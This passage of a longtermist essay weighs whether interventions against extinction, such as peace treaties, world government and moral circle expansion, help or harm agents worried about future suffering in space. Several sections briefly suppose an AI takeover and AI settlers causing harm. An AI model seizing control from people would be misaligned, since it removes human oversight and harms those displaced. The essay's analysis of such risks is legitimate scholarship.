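The kind of malevolence matters too. A widely used psychopathy test groups its items into two factors, one covering traits such as cruelty, manipulation and lack of guilt, and the other traits such as impulsiveness, reactive anger and unrealistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think people who score high on the first and low on the second are probably more dangerous than people who score high on both, because less impulsive people can hide their intentions for years. Someone mainly concerned with s-risks has a further reason to focus on them, because a patient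 leader is better placed to build a lasting regime, while an impulsive one may be more likely to blunder into a war. Most measures of psychopathy include impulsiveness, so screening that relied on them could catch many reckless people but miss the patient ones who most worry someone focused on s-risks.

Screening is difficult because a clever candidate can lie in an interview or questionnaire, and may have charmed or bribed former colleagues. Althaus and Baumann suggest research on tests that are harder to fool, perhaps including brain imaging, but warn that governments could misuse them to brand opponents as psychopaths. A tyrant could then use the tests to remove rivals. Checks and balances avoid this danger because they limit a leader's power without anyone having to diagnose the leader. Democracy and political stability may also keep malevolent people from gaining power, though many people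 already work on both.

Althaus and Baumann think work against malevolent leaders is good on almost all moral views. Their case is strongest for measures that prevent permanent cruel rule, since these reduce the worst suffering without necessarily making expansion more likely. A risk-averse agent of the kind Pettigrew describes would value these measures even more. Measures that only remove hot-headed leaders from nuclear command are less clearly good on every view, because more of their long-term benefit comes from making survival more likely.

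### World government

A stable world government would combine several of these changes. It could end wars between states, inspect dangerous laboratories everywhere and pool resources for large space projects. Pessimists may object that it would therefore make expansion much more likely.

One reply comes from Tomasik's broader case for compromise, in which he lists global governance as a way to encourage it. A common authority could stop the AI race he fears, hold rival states to a bargain, and prevent any one of them from settling space alone.

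That last power means that a world government could make survival more likely and expansion less likely. Suppose civilisation has a 90% chance of surviving under rival states until it can settle space, and ten states then each have an independent 20% chance of starting to settle it. The probability of expansion is about 80%. A world government that raised the chance of survival to 99% would still lower the probability of expansion if it had less than about an 81% chance of choosing to expand.

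If the government had a 95% chance of choosing to expand, the probability of expansion would rise to 94%, and its rule would have to make expansion about 15% less harmful to compensate. Tomasik's guesses about an AI race leave it uncertain whether it would. If rival states would certainly race and the government would certainly prevent it, harm would fall by 9% if a race makes the future 10% worse, which is too little, and by 33% if a race makes the future 50% worse, which is enough. If the chance of a race was only 40%, the 33% reduction would shrink to 17%, which is barely enough.

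Tyranny may be a bigger problem than expansion. A world government has no rivals to restrain it, and Althaus and Baumann fear that a global totalitarian regime could make harmful values permanent. In the favourable case just described, where a race was certain and would make the future 50% worse, the government reduces total expected harm by about 22%. If it also adds a 2% chance of permanent tyranny, and that future is twenty times as bad as the one otherwise expected under the government, total expected harm instead rises by about 8%. The 2% counts only the risk beyond that of a race between states, because the winner of a race might also become a global dictator.

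Agreement would be easiest before anyone leaves Earth. Tomasik calculates that even at the speed of light, representatives from across the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, would need about 110 million years to meet at a central point and send back their decisions. Checking whether groups in distant galaxies had kept their promises would be even harder. He therefore suggests that factions either divide up the reachable universe before launching the first probes or agree on what every probe will carry.

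Such an agreement might not require a full world government. States could give a common body the power to inspect launches and enforce rules against creating suffering minds, while keeping their own armies, courts and elections as checks on it. Tomasik similarly thinks surveillance is safer when citizens can also watch the people who watch them. This limited body would prevent fewer wars than a world government, so its side effect on survival would be smaller, and a tyrant who captured it would gain less power.

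## Moral circle expansion

Laws that protect digital minds will last only if enough people care about digital minds. Advocates of moral circle expansion try to spread that concern directly, usually starting with animals. Their work has no obvious connection with extinction, so an agent who thinks expansion into space is bad might expect to support their work without reservation.

In *Moral circle expansion*, Anthis and Paez (2021) say a community's moral circle has expanded if the community now gives more moral consideration to some entities that it used to give less than full consideration. They do not require the change to be an improvement, so people can agree that a circle has grown and still think the growth was a mistake. They also distinguish the circle people report from the one their choices imply. About 87% of American adults say that farmed animals can feel pain and discomfort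 roughly as humans can. Yet about 99% of US farmed animals live on factory farms, and the share of people who call themselves vegetarian has stayed around 5–6% since 1999. An intervention that changes only what people say will do little to improve the quality of the future.

### Why it mainly affects quality

In *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, Anthis (2018) separates population risks, which could reduce the number of beings in the far future, from quality risks, which could make their lives worse. He would rather reduce quality risks, mainly because he thinks the expected value of the far future is close to zero, so improving that future could achieve far more than making it more likely. He compares moral circle expansion with AI alignment because effective altruists generally favoured alignment as a way to reduce extinction risk. He accepts that the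 comparison is imperfect, since a misaligned AI might itself create huge numbers of sentient beings.

Anthis sees little reason for powerful beings to stop using weaker ones, as they always have. Our descendants might use sentient programs for labour, entertainment or experiments, or threaten to torture them to influence a rival. A program that mines asteroids could suffer but have no face or voice to arouse sympathy, so moral concern might keep expanding and still leave out such unfamiliar minds. Anthis puts the chance that moral concern never reaches all sentient beings at around 5–30%, an intuitive estimate that he says he is not prepared to justify. Anthis and Paez similarly think stagnation is a bigger danger than the return of old prejudices.

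Suppose there is a 20% chance, a figure within Anthis's range, that concern fails to reach all sentient beings, and that all the harm of expansion comes from those futures. A programme that lowered this chance to 19% would cut the expected harm of expansion by 5%. If the probability of expansion starts at 80%, the break-even condition implies that the programme would do net harm only if it raised that probability by more than 4.2 percentage points. That is more than fully preventing engineered pandemics would add in Tomasik's ranking.

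A 5% cut is too high an estimate, however, because changing human values will not help the victims of an AI with arbitrary goals, and people can cause suffering to beings they care about. If a quarter of the harm comes from such AI systems, and half of the rest falls on beings inside the circle, the cut is only about 1.9%. The programme could then raise the probability of expansion by about 1.5 points before it did net harm. A realistic campaign would also have a far smaller effect on quality, since lowering the chance of failure by a whole percentage point would be an extraordinary achievement.

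The effect also depends on whether concern for one group spreads to others. Anthis and Paez think that concern for farmed animals may be a gateway to concern for future beings who are very unlike us. They cite psychological studies finding that people who favour a strict hierarchy of humans over animals also tend to show more racial prejudice. William Wilberforce, who campaigned against the slave trade, also helped found an early animal protection society. But these are mostly correlations, and a general dislike of hierarchy could produce concern for several groups without one concern causing another. Growing wealth could also explain some of the historical pattern, although Anthis and Paez point out that Britain abolished its slave trade while it was still highly profitable.

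Spreading moral concern improves the long-term future only if the concern lasts. Anthis thinks moral progress could become permanent if the designers of a powerful AI fix its values, or if space settlers travel too far and too fast for later changes in values to reach them. A campaign would have to influence the right people before that point. Otherwise, Greaves and Tarsney's doubts that changes in values last apply too.

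Concern for digital minds may not have to spread very widely, because a minority that cares about them could pay others to treat them well. However, the outcome of a bargain depends on how much power each side has, so a larger group would still win better treatment for digital minds.

Anthis thinks the strongest argument against his own position is that technical research is more tractable. Computer scientists can sometimes prove a result, while an advocate may spend years without changing anyone's mind, or may even turn people against the cause. His argument for moral circle expansion therefore rests partly on how few people work on it. In 2018 he knew of only one organisation within effective altruism that was explicitly committed to it, the Sentience Institute, which he had co-founded. None of these arguments suggests that moral circle expansion has a large effect on survival, but it could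 still have one indirectly, through how newly concerned people use their money and votes.

### From wider concern to survival

People who come to care about more kinds of beings may conclude that more is at stake in human extinction. For example, someone who had cared only about humans could come to see the future as far more important if they also cared about the trillions of digital minds who might live well in it. If this led people to spend more on preventing extinction, moral circle expansion would have the side effect of making survival more likely.

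A campaign against factory farming and its effect on biosecurity, the prevention of dangerous outbreaks, illustrate how much could go wrong along the way.

1. The campaign has to make people care about farmed animals, and not just dislike one farming practice.
2. They have to extend that concern to beings who may live far in the future.
3. They have to think it is good to bring more of those beings into existence. Someone can want to protect every digital mind that exists without wanting there to be any.
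4. They have to expect those lives to be good on balance.
5. They have to give more to biosecurity, rather than to animal charities or to work on digital minds.
6. The extra money has to prevent an extinction that would otherwise have happened, in a world that goes on to expand.

The fourth step is especially weak for this campaign. Its leaflets describe an industry that keeps billions of animals in misery, which is a reason to expect that weaker beings will be treated badly in the future. Counting more beings raises the stakes of survival, but it makes survival look better only to people who expect those beings to live well. People who expect them to live badly may become less keen on expansion.

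The fifth step is weak because people already have strong reasons to want protection from pandemics. As Shulman and Thornley argue, ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much of this work, so concern for distant digital minds may add little to what governments would spend anyway. A new supporter of animal charities may even have less money left for other causes.

By a rough estimate, the side effect could be very small. Suppose the campaign persuades a million people, and 1% of them each give an extra $100 a year to biosecurity. That comes to $10 million over a decade. Shulman and Thornley's package would, on their higher estimate, lower catastrophic risk by half a percentage point for $400 billion. At that average rate, $10 million would lower the decade's risk by 0.0000125 percentage points.

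Now suppose the extra money does a hundred times as much good as the average, and every catastrophe it averts would have prevented expansion. The probability of expansion rises by 0.00125 percentage points, so the campaign has to cut the harm of expansion by about one part in 64,000 to break even. A million people are about one in 8,000 of the world's population. If everyone had equal influence, and persuading everyone alive would cut the harm by an eighth, persuading a million people would be just enough. If the extra money did only the average amount of good, persuading a million would be enough even if persuading everyone would cut the harm by only about an eighth of 1%.

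This comparison favours the campaign if its supporters pass their values on, and counts against it if they lose interest before anyone builds digital minds. An agent who thinks expansion is bad should therefore worry most about campaigns that raise large sums for survival but change people's values only briefly.

Wider moral concern could also make survival more likely by making the future better. Upside-focused donors who see civilisation becoming kinder may value its survival more and give more to protect it. They would have to notice the change, believe it will last and adjust their budgets. Many people who fund work against extinction do so because they do not want everyone alive to die, and a kinder future would hardly affect that reason.

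Even if every donor responded, the quality effect would probably be much larger. Suppose kinder values make survival worth 1% more to upside-focused donors, who then spend 1% more on work that currently lowers extinction risk by one percentage point. Unless returns to spending increase, the extra money lowers the risk by at most another 0.01 points. For someone who thinks expansion is bad, a cut in harm of about 0.0125% would offset this. A change in values large enough to make survival worth 1% more to optimists would probably reduce harm by many times that amount.

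The exception is when donors believe in an improvement that has not happened. If people say they care about digital minds but keep creating them as cheap tools, donors might spend more on survival even though the quality of the future has not improved. In the usual case, as Trammell notes, worlds that survive because of greater compassion tend to be better ones.

Preventing extinction could also widen moral concern in two ways. Campaigns against extinction ask people to think about future generations, and sometimes about digital minds, which may lead them to care about such beings. Some of this work, such as careful development of AI, may also delay the point at which humanity's values become fixed, leaving more time for concern to grow. The longtermist who proposed these two links, and the two from wider concern to survival, considers all four speculative. He thinks they justify only small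 changes of view, partly because it would be suspicious if work on one goal happened to be ideal for another. That seems right, since the arguments identify possible mechanisms but include no estimates of how often they work.

### Concern that makes people more cautious

People who care about animals and digital minds may be less willing to send them into space. In *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, Tomasik fears that future humans will make other planets habitable, seed them with life or run sentient simulations without thinking about the animals involved. A society that shared this fear might delay or forbid such projects, in which case moral circle expansion would make survival less likely.

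There is a little experimental evidence for this. Animal Charity Evaluators recruited over 600 people online and showed each of them a leaflet about the cruelty of animal farming, the environmental damage it causes, or homelessness. Participants then rated policies affecting wild animals. Those who had read either leaflet about farming were more opposed to creating new habitats, whether by terraforming or in digital ecosystems, than those who had read about homelessness. If the farming leaflets had no effect, a difference this large would appear by chance about 1% of the time.

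The questions about terraforming and digital ecosystems were exploratory, however, and the survey recorded opinions rather than behaviour. The environmental leaflet also seemed to make people less willing to intervene in nature to help wild animals, while the cruelty leaflet had no effect on this. Some participants may therefore have objected to terraforming because they dislike interfering with nature, rather than because they feared for the animals. Such people might accept a vast civilisation of digital workers if it did not alter Mars.

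Public caution may also do little to prevent expansion if other groups are free to go ahead. In the earlier example of ten states that might each start to settle space, one state's refusal would lower the probability of expansion only from about 80% to about 78%. The remaining settlers might be less concerned about suffering than the people who stayed behind, so refusing could make expansion slightly less likely but more cruel. A shared rule against creating minds that suffer would avoid this problem, though it would affect how humane expansion is more than how likely it is.

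If caution lowered the probability of expansion into space from 80% to 79.9%, a strict negative utilitarian would gain as much as from a 0.125% cut in harm. An upside-focused agent would lose, and would need the value of the future to rise by about 0.125% to make up for it. Moral circle expansion could therefore trouble either group through its effect on survival, depending on whether new supporters become more eager to fill space or more afraid of what they would put there. The experiment gives some reason to expect fear, but it tested attitudes to only a few projects, immediately after people had read a leaflet.

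### Compassion that adds to suffering

Wider concern could also increase suffering even if it didn't change the chance of survival. Vinding's *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering* quotes Tomasik, who says that most people who care about wild animals in a general way want to preserve their habitats. People who care about digital minds in the same way might try to create as many happy ones as possible, and some of these would suffer.

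The argument about habitats depends on what life is like for most wild animals. Tomasik (2016), in *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering*, argues that most wild animals that are born have more bad experiences than good ones. If he is right, protecting a forest preserves a great deal of suffering. Even an optimist about space could accept this reasoning, because it does not assume that survival is bad.

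In *Does the Animal-Rights Movement Encourage Wilderness Preservation?*, Tomasik (2013) worries that animal advocates may create more defenders of wilderness. Some advocates think wilderness is best for the animals who live there, but Tomasik expects many of them to change their minds, as he did, when they learn how much suffering nature contains. He is more troubled by people who value nature for its own sake, because they also oppose less destructive attempts to help wild animals. He still thinks the animal movement is plausibly good on balance, but considers it safest to campaign explicitly against wild-animal suffering.

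Vinding extends the worry to space with a calculation. Suppose a civilisation creates 10³⁰ beings who each live for a hundred years, and accepts one day of the worst suffering for every ten years of sublime happiness. It could then allow more than 10²⁸ years of such suffering. Even if it required 10¹⁵ times as much happiness for each day of suffering, it could allow more than 10,000 billion years. These figures are the most the rule permits, not forecasts, and a civilisation that cared this much about suffering might cause far less. But a civilisation could care about every being, give suffering a heavy weight, and still allow a large total amount of it.

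*Why I'm Skeptical of Moral Circle Expansion as a Cause Area*, an essay by a negative-leaning utilitarian, goes further and suggests that antinatalists, who think it is wrong to create new lives, might want to narrow the moral circle. It argues that people with large circles will probably want large populations, and that natural selection favours values that promote life. The selection argument is not a specific objection to wider concern, since people with narrow circles can also want large populations. The essay also says that a sadist who cares what happens to many beings could have a large moral circle, but the sadist would not be giving those beings more moral consideration in Anthis and Paez's sense.

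Vinding thinks wider concern is quite beneficial in expectation. He puts a low but significant probability on narrower concern leading to less suffering, for instance because people who ignore certain beings also make less effort to create them. His preferred strategy is to widen concern while persuading people to give more weight to suffering. He wants both because people who care deeply about suffering may still overlook most of the beings who suffer, and people with wide concern but no special concern for suffering may accept a great deal of it for the sake of a large and mostly happy population.

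This remedy does not deal with the survival side effect. Suppose a campaign for digital minds leads to laws that cut suffering per mind by 2%. The campaign also shares its fundraising with a biosecurity group, which raises the probability of expansion from 80% to 82%. It tells supporters that every new happy mind makes the world better, which leads settlers to create 3% more minds. The two-point rise is unrealistically large, but it makes the calculation easy to follow. Let *H* be the harm of expansion without the campaign, for someone who counts only suffering.

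| Version of the campaign | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| No campaign | 0.800*H* |
| Campaign as described | 0.828*H* |
| Separate fundraising, same message | 0.808*H* |
| Shared fundraising, new message | 0.804*H* |
| Separate fundraising and new message | 0.784*H* |

Separating the fundraising removes the rise in the probability of expansion, but settlers still create the extra minds. The new message is that supporters should not create more minds at the risk of severe suffering. In this example, it removes the 3% increase in the number of minds, but the biosecurity group still receives its money. Either change alone leaves expected harm higher than with no campaign, and the campaign is beneficial only with both. In practice, the new message might also weaken some supporters' interest in survival, but the biosecurity group could still spend what the joint appeals had already raised.

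The wording of the new message affects who will support it. Anthis reports that he never meets people who want to keep their moral circle small, which helps explain why people who disagree on other questions can agree on wider concern. Many people who share that concern would not agree that creating happy minds has no value. They could more easily support a rule against creating a digital mind without good evidence that it will not suffer severely. Such a rule would prevent much of the harm Vinding fears without requiring agreement on how much happiness is worth.

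## How large the side effects are and how far they can be known

A vaccine programme, a peace treaty and a campaign for digital minds may all make survival more likely, but by very different amounts. The table compares the main interventions for an agent who thinks expansion is bad. The third column gives the reduction in harm needed to offset the survival side effect, and the fourth gives a reduction the intervention might achieve.

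| Intervention | Change in probability of expansion | Cut that offsets it | Cut it might achieve | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing the largest engineered pandemics | +1.9 points | 2.4% | 1.1% | Change: published estimate. Achieved cut: illustration |
| Preventing nuclear war | +1.2 points | 1.5% | 1.2% | Change: published estimate. Achieved cut: illustration |
| Preventing natural pandemics | +0.2 points | 0.3% | 0.7% | Change: published estimate. Achieved cut: illustration |
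| Preventing AI takeover | −0.5 to +0.5 points | At most 0.6% | 1.1–1.4% | Change: published estimate. Achieved cut: illustration |
| Government package against catastrophes | +0.01 to +0.07 points | 0.02–0.09% | 0.02–0.09% | Illustration, starting from a published estimate of catastrophic risk |
| Treaty that eases rivalry | +0.08 points | 0.1% | 0.8% | Illustration |
| World government | +14 points, or a fall if it is reluctant to expand | 15%, or none | 9–33%, before counting tyranny | Illustration |
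| Keeping malevolent people from power | Probably a rise | Unknown | Possibly large | No estimate |
| Safer bargaining between AI systems | Probably little or none | Probably little or none | Large if threats cause much of the suffering | No estimate |
| Persuading a million people to widen their moral concern | Up to +0.001 points, or a fall | At most 0.002% | 0.005% | Illustration |

The interventions differ enormously in scale, since the first four remove a danger completely and the last is a single campaign. It therefore makes more sense to compare the two cuts within a row than to compare different rows.

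The published changes in the first four rows come from Tomasik's ranking in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which combines the 2008 survey with his own assumptions. They are rough, but the survey records what people who had studied these dangers believed. The quality effects have no comparable support. For pandemics and nuclear war, the table's figures are based on the assumption that a disaster would make the survivors' future 14% worse. That would be true if a disaster raised the chance of an AI race from 40% to 60% and a race doubled the harm. The 14% figure is high for pandemics, which are less likely than wars to start a race.

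The rows for AI takeover and the government package are based on the assumption that AI settlers would do a quarter more harm than humans. If they would do less harm, preventing a takeover would lower the quality of the future. The last row is based on the assumptions that everyone has equal influence and that persuading everyone would remove 37.5% of the harm, the share that changes in human values could still affect in the earlier example.

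Some verdicts also depend on who would replace us. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) estimates a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If no species did, it estimates a chance of around 50% that aliens would settle our part of the universe. On these figures, the chance that the space would stay empty is at most 25%. If the replacements would do as much harm as humans, the cut needed to offset preventing engineered pandemics falls from 2.4% to 0.6%, and prevention becomes beneficial.

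Tomasik's guess for another species is only about 10%. Neither figure comes from a model of how intelligence evolves, so the conclusion about engineered pandemics depends on which guess one accepts.

Effects on the quality of the future can matter more than effects on survival for optimists too. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero but make the future 5% less valuable through authoritarian control and lost diversity. An optimist should reject it, because the expected value would fall from 99% to 95% of what a safe and free future would offer. If the same control made expansion 5% more harmful, a pessimist should also reject it, because expected harm would rise by about 6%.

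### Gains that may not last

Human extinction is permanent, but later generations can repeal a law or abandon a moral view. An agent should therefore multiply the reduction in harm by the chance that the improvement lasts long enough to affect what happens in space. The lowest chance that would be enough is the reduction an intervention needs divided by the reduction it might achieve. This is about 13% for the treaty in the table and about a third for the campaign.

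Whether a gain passes this test depends on how long it has to last. Suppose there is a 2% chance of losing it each year. Its chance of surviving is then 67% after 20 years, 36% after 50 and 13% after 100. At that rate, the campaign would be worthwhile if the values of future settlers became fixed within about 54 years, and harmful if they became fixed later.

Forethought thinks values could well become fixed this century. A dominant government or alliance could write a constitution, build an AI system whose goal is to enforce it, and give that system control of the police and the army. It could store copies of the system in many places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted from its goals. Power could also last if leaders stopped ageing, or if they designed citizens who would never want to rebel. Even without a single dominant power, whoever first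 claimed a star system might be able to hold it indefinitely, since attacking across light-years could be much harder than defending.

A short period of control could lead to a much longer one. A government that can hold power for ten years might use them to secure another twenty, and then use those to secure another forty. An early victory for decent or cruel values might therefore last, even if nobody could make it permanent at the time.

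Forethought expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely possible futures differ in value, to shrink by about a third this century. It attributes most of that reduction to events other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. In its 2026 paper, it judges lock-in, the entry of civilisation into a state it is very unlikely to leave, to be at least as likely this century as extinction. These judgements depend heavily on the arrival of AI that can do most of what humans can. The mechanisms of lock-in show only that some values could last, and those may not be the values that a campaign for animals has spread.

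Someone who thinks that only extinction has lasting effects would have to give up the long-term case for more than moral circle expansion. Forethought points out that if we cannot predictably make one civilisation better than another, we have no long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover that would only replace our civilisation with a different one. A pessimist who took this view would see no lasting benefit from peace or better government to offset the harm of making survival more likely, and would have little reason to care whether humans or AI settled space.

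An improvement might also happen without our efforts. Tomasik notes that compromise could benefit everyone, so intelligent descendants might arrive at it whatever we do. But he also gives examples of people and movements that changed events, such as Stanislav Petrov, who helped avert an accidental nuclear war, and the 1982 American protests against nuclear weapons, which may have softened Ronald Reagan's policy. He puts the chance that avoiding an AI race depends on our actions at "definitely above 33%" and thinks a realistic figure would be higher. He suggests multiplying the expected benefits and harms of our actions by this chance.

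The treaty in the table lowers the chance of a peacetime race from 40% to 39%. If it can do so only in the one-third of cases where the outcome is open, its cut in harm falls from 0.8% to about 0.35%, which is still more than three times the required cut. Estimates that already allow for what would have happened anyway should not be discounted again. The same reasoning applies to survival side effects, because another government or charity might have prevented the same pandemic.

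### Dangers in later centuries

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that high continuing risk makes it less valuable to reduce risk now, because a civilisation that survives one catastrophe may be destroyed by the next. His simplest model gives every century the same value and the same risk of extinction. The expected value of the future is four times that of a single century if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand times if it is 0.1%.

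In the simple model, removing a tenth of this century's risk while leaving later risks unchanged is worth a tenth of a century, whatever the level of risk. When the risk is high, removing a tenth of it raises the chance of survival by more, but the expected future after survival is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. By contrast, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth only a tenth as much when the risk falls from 20% to 19% as when it falls from 2% to 1%.

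Reducing extinction risk today is much more valuable if the current dangerous period is short. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries of human survival. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same reduction is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety.

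Thorstad doubts that safety will come soon. Greater wisdom or international unity might reduce risk, but he sees no good argument that they would reduce it enough. New safety technologies can be dangerous too, because a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it.

For an agent who thinks expansion is bad, later dangers reduce the harm of the survival side effect and the benefit of better quality by the same factor. Suppose an intervention raises the chance of surviving this century from 80% to 81%, and half of the civilisations that survive would die out later, before expanding. The probability of expansion then rises from 40% to 40.5%. The break-even cut is 0.5/40.5, or 1.23%, the same as if every survivor expanded. The later dangers halve the stakes but don't change whether the intervention is good or bad.

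The calculation changes if the intervention also reduces later risks. Suppose civilisation must survive five centuries before it can expand, with a 20% risk of catastrophe in each. Its chance of surviving all five is about 32.8%. Lowering the risk to 19% in the first century alone raises this to 33.2%, and the break-even cut is 1.2%. An institution that kept the risk at 19% for all five centuries would raise it to 34.9%, and the break-even cut would be 6%. A pessimist should therefore ask how long an institution will protect against catastrophe, as well as how long it will protect digital minds.

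### Conclusions that suit everyone

Effective altruists use the term "suspicious convergence" for a claim that one option is best for two quite different goals. A typical case is an opera lover who argues that donating to the opera does the most for the arts and then, on meeting someone who cares about poverty, that it also does the most for human welfare. When there are many options and two goals are only loosely related, the best option for one is rarely the best for the other, even if many options are good for both. Similarly, tall people tend to be heavy, but the tallest person in a stadium is unlikely to be the heaviest.

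Using the figures for pandemics and war, an optimist would rank preventing engineered pandemics first, nuclear war second and natural pandemics third, because added survival and better quality both count as benefits. A pessimist would reverse the order, because complete prevention raises expected harm by about 1.3% for engineered pandemics and 0.2% for nuclear war, and lowers it by about 0.4% for natural pandemics. Anyone who says biosecurity is the best choice for every longtermist has to explain why these figures are badly wrong.

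It is much less surprising for an intervention to be good for both groups without being the best for either. A treaty that eases rivalry can be good for both because both want its main effect, a lower chance of an AI race. When a lifelong animal advocate becomes a longtermist and finds that the same charity is still the best one, or someone who works on pandemics finds that pessimists should support that work too, suspicion is a reason to check the argument more carefully. It can't replace checking, because a biased person can still be right.

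The claim that survival side effects always cancel out is equally suspect. They would cancel exactly only if the cut in harm equaled its break-even value. There is no general reason for the two to be equal, and in the table the achieved cut ranges from less than half the break-even value to almost eight times it. Pessimists can make the opposite mistake of finding a hidden survival effect in every project they already disliked. Both kinds of claim need a mechanism and at least a rough estimate of the size of its effect.

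### When the range includes both verdicts

The plausible range for the size of a side effect may be too wide to show whether an intervention raises or lowers expected harm. Suppose an intervention cuts the harm of expansion by between 0.1% and 5%, and makes expansion more likely by between 0% and 1% of its starting probability. In the best case, expected harm falls by 5%. In the worst case, it rises by about 0.9% (1.01 × 0.999 ≈ 1.009).

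An agent can still calculate an average by deciding how likely each value is. The table gives this average for three sets of beliefs about the cut in harm, with an average rise of 0.5% in the probability of expansion.

| Beliefs about the cut in harm | Expected change in total harm |
|---|---|
| Every value from 0.1% to 5% is equally likely | −2.1% |
| The cut is as likely to be 0.1–0.2% as 1–2%, and so on for every doubling | −0.8% |
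| There is a 95% chance of 0.1% and a 5% chance of 5% | +0.15% |

The third set might suit someone who thinks a large improvement is possible but very unlikely to last. All three sets fit the same range, and little evidence favors one over the others.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls this predicament complex cluelessness, in which we have real reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. A pessimist, for example, has one reason to support peace, because it may prevent a reckless AI race, and another to oppose it, because it may prevent extinction. An act can have many unknown consequences without creating this problem. If you hold a door for a stranger, you might change which child the stranger conceives, and that child might become a tyrant. But the same might happen if you let the door close, and nothing makes either possibility more likely, so Greaves thinks we can let them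 cancel. The pessimist's reasons concern different mechanisms, so they have no such symmetry to make them cancel.

Cluelessness also differs from a tie, which any small improvement to one option would break. In the worked example, raising both ends of the range for the cut in harm by 0.05 percentage points still leaves a worst case in which expected harm rises by over 0.8%, so an agent who could not decide before still cannot.

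Expected value is a sum over possible outcomes. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that we cannot assign values to the many relevant futures we have never thought of. DiGiovanni therefore uses a broader measure, unawareness-inclusive expected value, which allows for possibilities we have missed, and concludes that we cannot say which of two strategies has the higher value on this measure.

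The possibilities we have missed matter even if they seem as likely to be good as bad, because when we discover one, it usually points in a particular direction and changes what we expect of the rest. Tomasik's change of mind about catastrophic risks shows how much difference a single consideration can make. Someone who had drawn up a range of values in 2013 without considering extinction could easily have left out the one that reversed the conclusion.

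### Choosing without a settled estimate

One reply is that we have to choose something, so we should act on our best guess. Refusing to give a number doesn't prevent the consequences, and our judgements may be at least slightly better than chance. If no option is better than another, following the guess has made nothing worse. DiGiovanni's side answers that being forced to choose doesn't give us a reason to prefer one option, and that the choice of number is arbitrary. Someone who suspends judgement about total consequences can still be guided by honesty, compassion or loyalty, so it matters whether the best guess deserves any weight.

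The reply is most convincing when different reasonable guesses lead to the same choice. The treaty still passes its test if we discount the gain by two-thirds. But preventing nuclear war fails its test if a disaster makes the survivors' future 14% worse and passes if it makes that future 20% worse, so relying on a best guess here is close to choosing arbitrarily between two nearby numbers.

Another approach is to set aside the effects we cannot estimate and judge by the others. A law against painful training methods for digital minds would reduce suffering by a fairly clear route, but we cannot estimate its effect on survival, so an agent might ignore survival and support the law. It is hard to decide which effects to set aside. In the case of nuclear war, a pessimist could say that the survey gives us an estimate of extinction risk but that nobody can estimate the effect of war on future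 values, which makes preventing war look harmful. Someone else could say that we can estimate only the deaths and suffering of the war, which makes prevention look excellent. The method gives a clear answer only after people have agreed which effects to set aside, and a person's existing loyalties could easily influence that choice.

Preferring short causal chains is a more principled way to draw the line, because each extra step is another chance for an effect to fail. If a campaign against factory farming must succeed at six separate steps before it prevents an extinction, and each has a 50% chance, the chain works less than 2% of the time. Even at 80% per step, it works only about a quarter of the time. By contrast, a law that bans a painful training method needs few steps to reduce suffering once companies are using that method.

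This is a reason to give remote effects less weight, but many remote effects could still add up to more than one direct effect. The preference for direct effects also counts against some effects on the quality of the future, because a leaflet about chickens has to influence many people and institutions before it changes how settlers treat digital minds. It also makes a pessimist more confident that preventing engineered pandemics has an unwelcome side effect, since the route from a deadly pathogen to extinction is short. The pessimist has the strongest case for projects that reduce suffering by a short route and affect survival only by a long one.

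## What agents who think survival is bad can still support

If an intervention fails the break-even condition for an agent who thinks expansion is bad, a different version of the same project may still pass. Tomasik, for example, saw a case for preventing disasters but not for shelters or space colonies that only help people outlast them. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he makes a possible exception for recovery measures that also keep society stable through disasters well short of extinction. A large grain reserve might qualify, since it could prevent riots after a failed harvest as well as feed the last survivors of a much worse disaster.

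Gloor is less sure that recovery aid is harmful. If it only made rebuilding more likely, he would count it as bad for downside-focused agents, because the rebuilt civilisation could expand and might well be crueller than ours. But most real projects have other effects. Stocks of emergency food, or ways to make food without farms, might only speed up a recovery that would happen anyway, and people who rebuild from a higher starting point might build something better. But a reader of his analysis pointed out that a faster recovery leaves less time for post-war hostility to fade before people develop advanced AI.

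The more confident a pessimist is that civilisation would recover from a catastrophe unaided, the less reason they have to object to recovery aid. Suppose survivors would recover 90% of the time, and their future would then be 14% worse than ours. If the expected harm without a catastrophe is 1, the expected harm after one is 0.90 × 1.14, or about 1.03. If food aid makes the rebuilt future only 10% worse than ours, it lowers the expected harm as long as the chance of recovery stays below about 93%. If survivors were 99% likely to recover anyway, aid could add at most one percentage point to that chance, so it would lower the expected harm even if it only made the rebuilt future 12% worse instead of 14%.

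### Safeguards, offsets and trades

An agent can also ask for additions to a project. Suppose a project raises the probability of expansion by 1% of its starting value and cuts the harm of expansion by 0.5%. Expected harm then rises by about 0.5%. If the project also funds s-risk safeguards that cut the harm by a further 1%, expected harm instead falls by about 0.5%. For a project to prevent AI takeover, the safeguards might include research on surrogate goals or on keeping early systems easy to correct.

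| What goes ahead | Expected harm, with 1 for doing nothing |
|---|---|
| The intervention alone | 1.005 |
| The intervention with safeguards | 0.995 |
| The safeguards alone | 0.990 |

A pessimist who controlled all the money would pay for the safeguards alone. The combined project makes sense for them if other people will carry out the intervention anyway, or will pay for the safeguards only as part of a joint effort. If the safeguards would have gone ahead regardless, adding the intervention makes the future worse in the pessimist's view.

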